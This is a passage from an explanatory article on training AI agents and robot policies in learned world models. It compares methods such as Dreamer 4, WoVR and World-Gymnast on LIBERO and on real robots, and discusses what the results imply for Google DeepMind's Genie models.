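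### Ways to limit the errors

In Dreamer 4, the part of the network that predicts the next frame has no access to the agent's task. If it did, it might generate a diamond because the agent was looking for one. The researchers also trained it on ordinary stretches of play, rather than selecting the successful ones, so that it wouldn't predict success too often.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, tried two other remedies on robot-control models. To give errors less time to build up, they started some of the imagined attempts just before a critical moment, such as a grasp the robot often gets wrong. They also paused training to collect real attempts by the improved policy, which they used to update the world model.

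Their tests used LIBERO, which runs in a conventional simulator, so they measured transfer out of the generated world. Apart from the starting models, every method in the table had the same budget of 2,500 attempts in the simulator for each group of tasks:

| Method | Starting from one demonstration per task | Starting from all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Reinforcement learning in the simulator itself | 44.6% | 89.7% |
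| WMPO, an earlier world-model method | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

Practice in the generated world worked better than practice in the simulator because the budget was limited. The simulator method could learn only from its 2,500 attempts, while the world-model methods used theirs to build a world where the robot could practise much more. Reliability mattered most on the long tasks, where, with one demonstration per task, WMPO left the success rate at 13.8% and WoVR raised it to 35.8%. But the world models had learned from attempts at these same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot could learn an unfamiliar task this way.

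*HaWMPO* (2026) trains an additional model to estimate how unreliable each of the robot's imagined attempts is, then gives the less reliable ones less influence on the policy. This also improved results on LIBERO, but the researchers chose the signs of unreliability by hand and may have missed some kinds of error. *Sword* (2026) trains world models on altered images and on their own predictions to make them less likely to break down when the lighting changes or objects move.

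For Pong, Lu and colleagues gave the ball more weight when training the world models. Policies trained in four of the five improved models did better in the real game, by 6 to 12 points, but all of them still lost on average.

### From generated video to real robots

A policy that succeeds on LIBERO still has to be tested in the physical world. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) proposes a standard procedure in which researchers train a policy inside a fixed world model and test it in a conventional simulator. It treats transfer to a physical robot as a separate question.

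Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, tested that transfer directly. They started with OpenVLA-OFT, one of the models that often ignored its instructions in the LIBERO tests. For each task, it made eight attempts in a world model that had learned from robot videos, and GPT-4o judged each attempt a success (1) or a failure (0). The training signal for attempt $k$ was

$$\hat A_k=\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma},$$

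where $r_k$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, each gets a signal of about 1.6 and each failure gets about −0.5. If all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from, so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

The researchers then ran the policy on a real robot, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks:

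| Task on the real robot | Demonstrations only | Practice in a conventional simulator | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

This is the strongest of these results for transfer out of a generated world, because the policy trained in the world model had not practised the four tasks there. The policy trained in the conventional simulator had practised on digital copies of them and still did worse on three. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since that policy also received partial rewards for coming close. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of "as much as 18x", comes from the blue sink, where the success rate started at only 4%. Averaged over the four tasks, it rose from about 29%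 to 68%.

Sharma and colleagues measured some of the paper's other gains inside the world model. Adding distracting objects to the practice scenes raised the success rate there from 74% to 78%, and adding new instructions raised it to 81%. The introduction nevertheless lists both changes as contributing to better real-robot performance.

They also used a picture of the real test scene to train the policy in a generated version of it before the robot moved. The policy's success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at the other tasks. This was not a zero-shot result, because the training had changed the policy's weights for that specific scene, even though the robot hadn't physically practised there.

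Other robot results are similar. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that practice in PlayWorld's learned simulator improved performance on real robots. *WorldSample* (2026), which mixes generated experience with real practice, achieved higher success rates than methods using real practice alone or other world models. The other world models did worst on precise tasks such as inserting a part, where the generated data was less accurate.

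Training in a simulated text environment can work better than training in the real one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found that search agents trained on a simulated search engine scored 50.3%, while those trained on a live one scored 45.6%. The researchers could make the simulated results deliberately difficult, so the agents met problems that seldom arise in ordinary searches. A text simulator avoids the visual errors of a generated 3D world, but this one needed a detailed starting description to work well.

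### What this means for Genie

Google DeepMind has long presented its Genie models as places to train agents. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, it said researchers could use the model to create new environments "to train and test embodied AI agents". When it announced Genie 3, Google DeepMind (2025) said world models make it possible to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". For Genie 4, the company lists worlds where agents like SIMA "can learn new skills" as a future application.

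As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind appears to have published no results from training an agent in Genie 4. The SIMA 2 experiment in Genie 3 remains its main published evidence for training agents in generated worlds.

The successes of Dreamer 4 and the robot models make the idea more plausible, but they came in an easier setting, where the world models had learned from recordings of the same game or similar robots. Researchers could therefore expect the models to be fairly accurate about the test environment. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their world model fails when the starting picture is too different from its training data. Genie's promise is that an agent could practise in almost any world, including ones nobody has recorded.

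The available actions also limit what an agent can learn. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 Minecraft tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several world models. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's world model and 5 in the best of the others. The researchers couldn't include Genie 3, because it offered only camera movement and a single general "interact" button. An agent could use Genie 3 to practise finding a workbench, but not choosing a recipe and crafting an axe at it.
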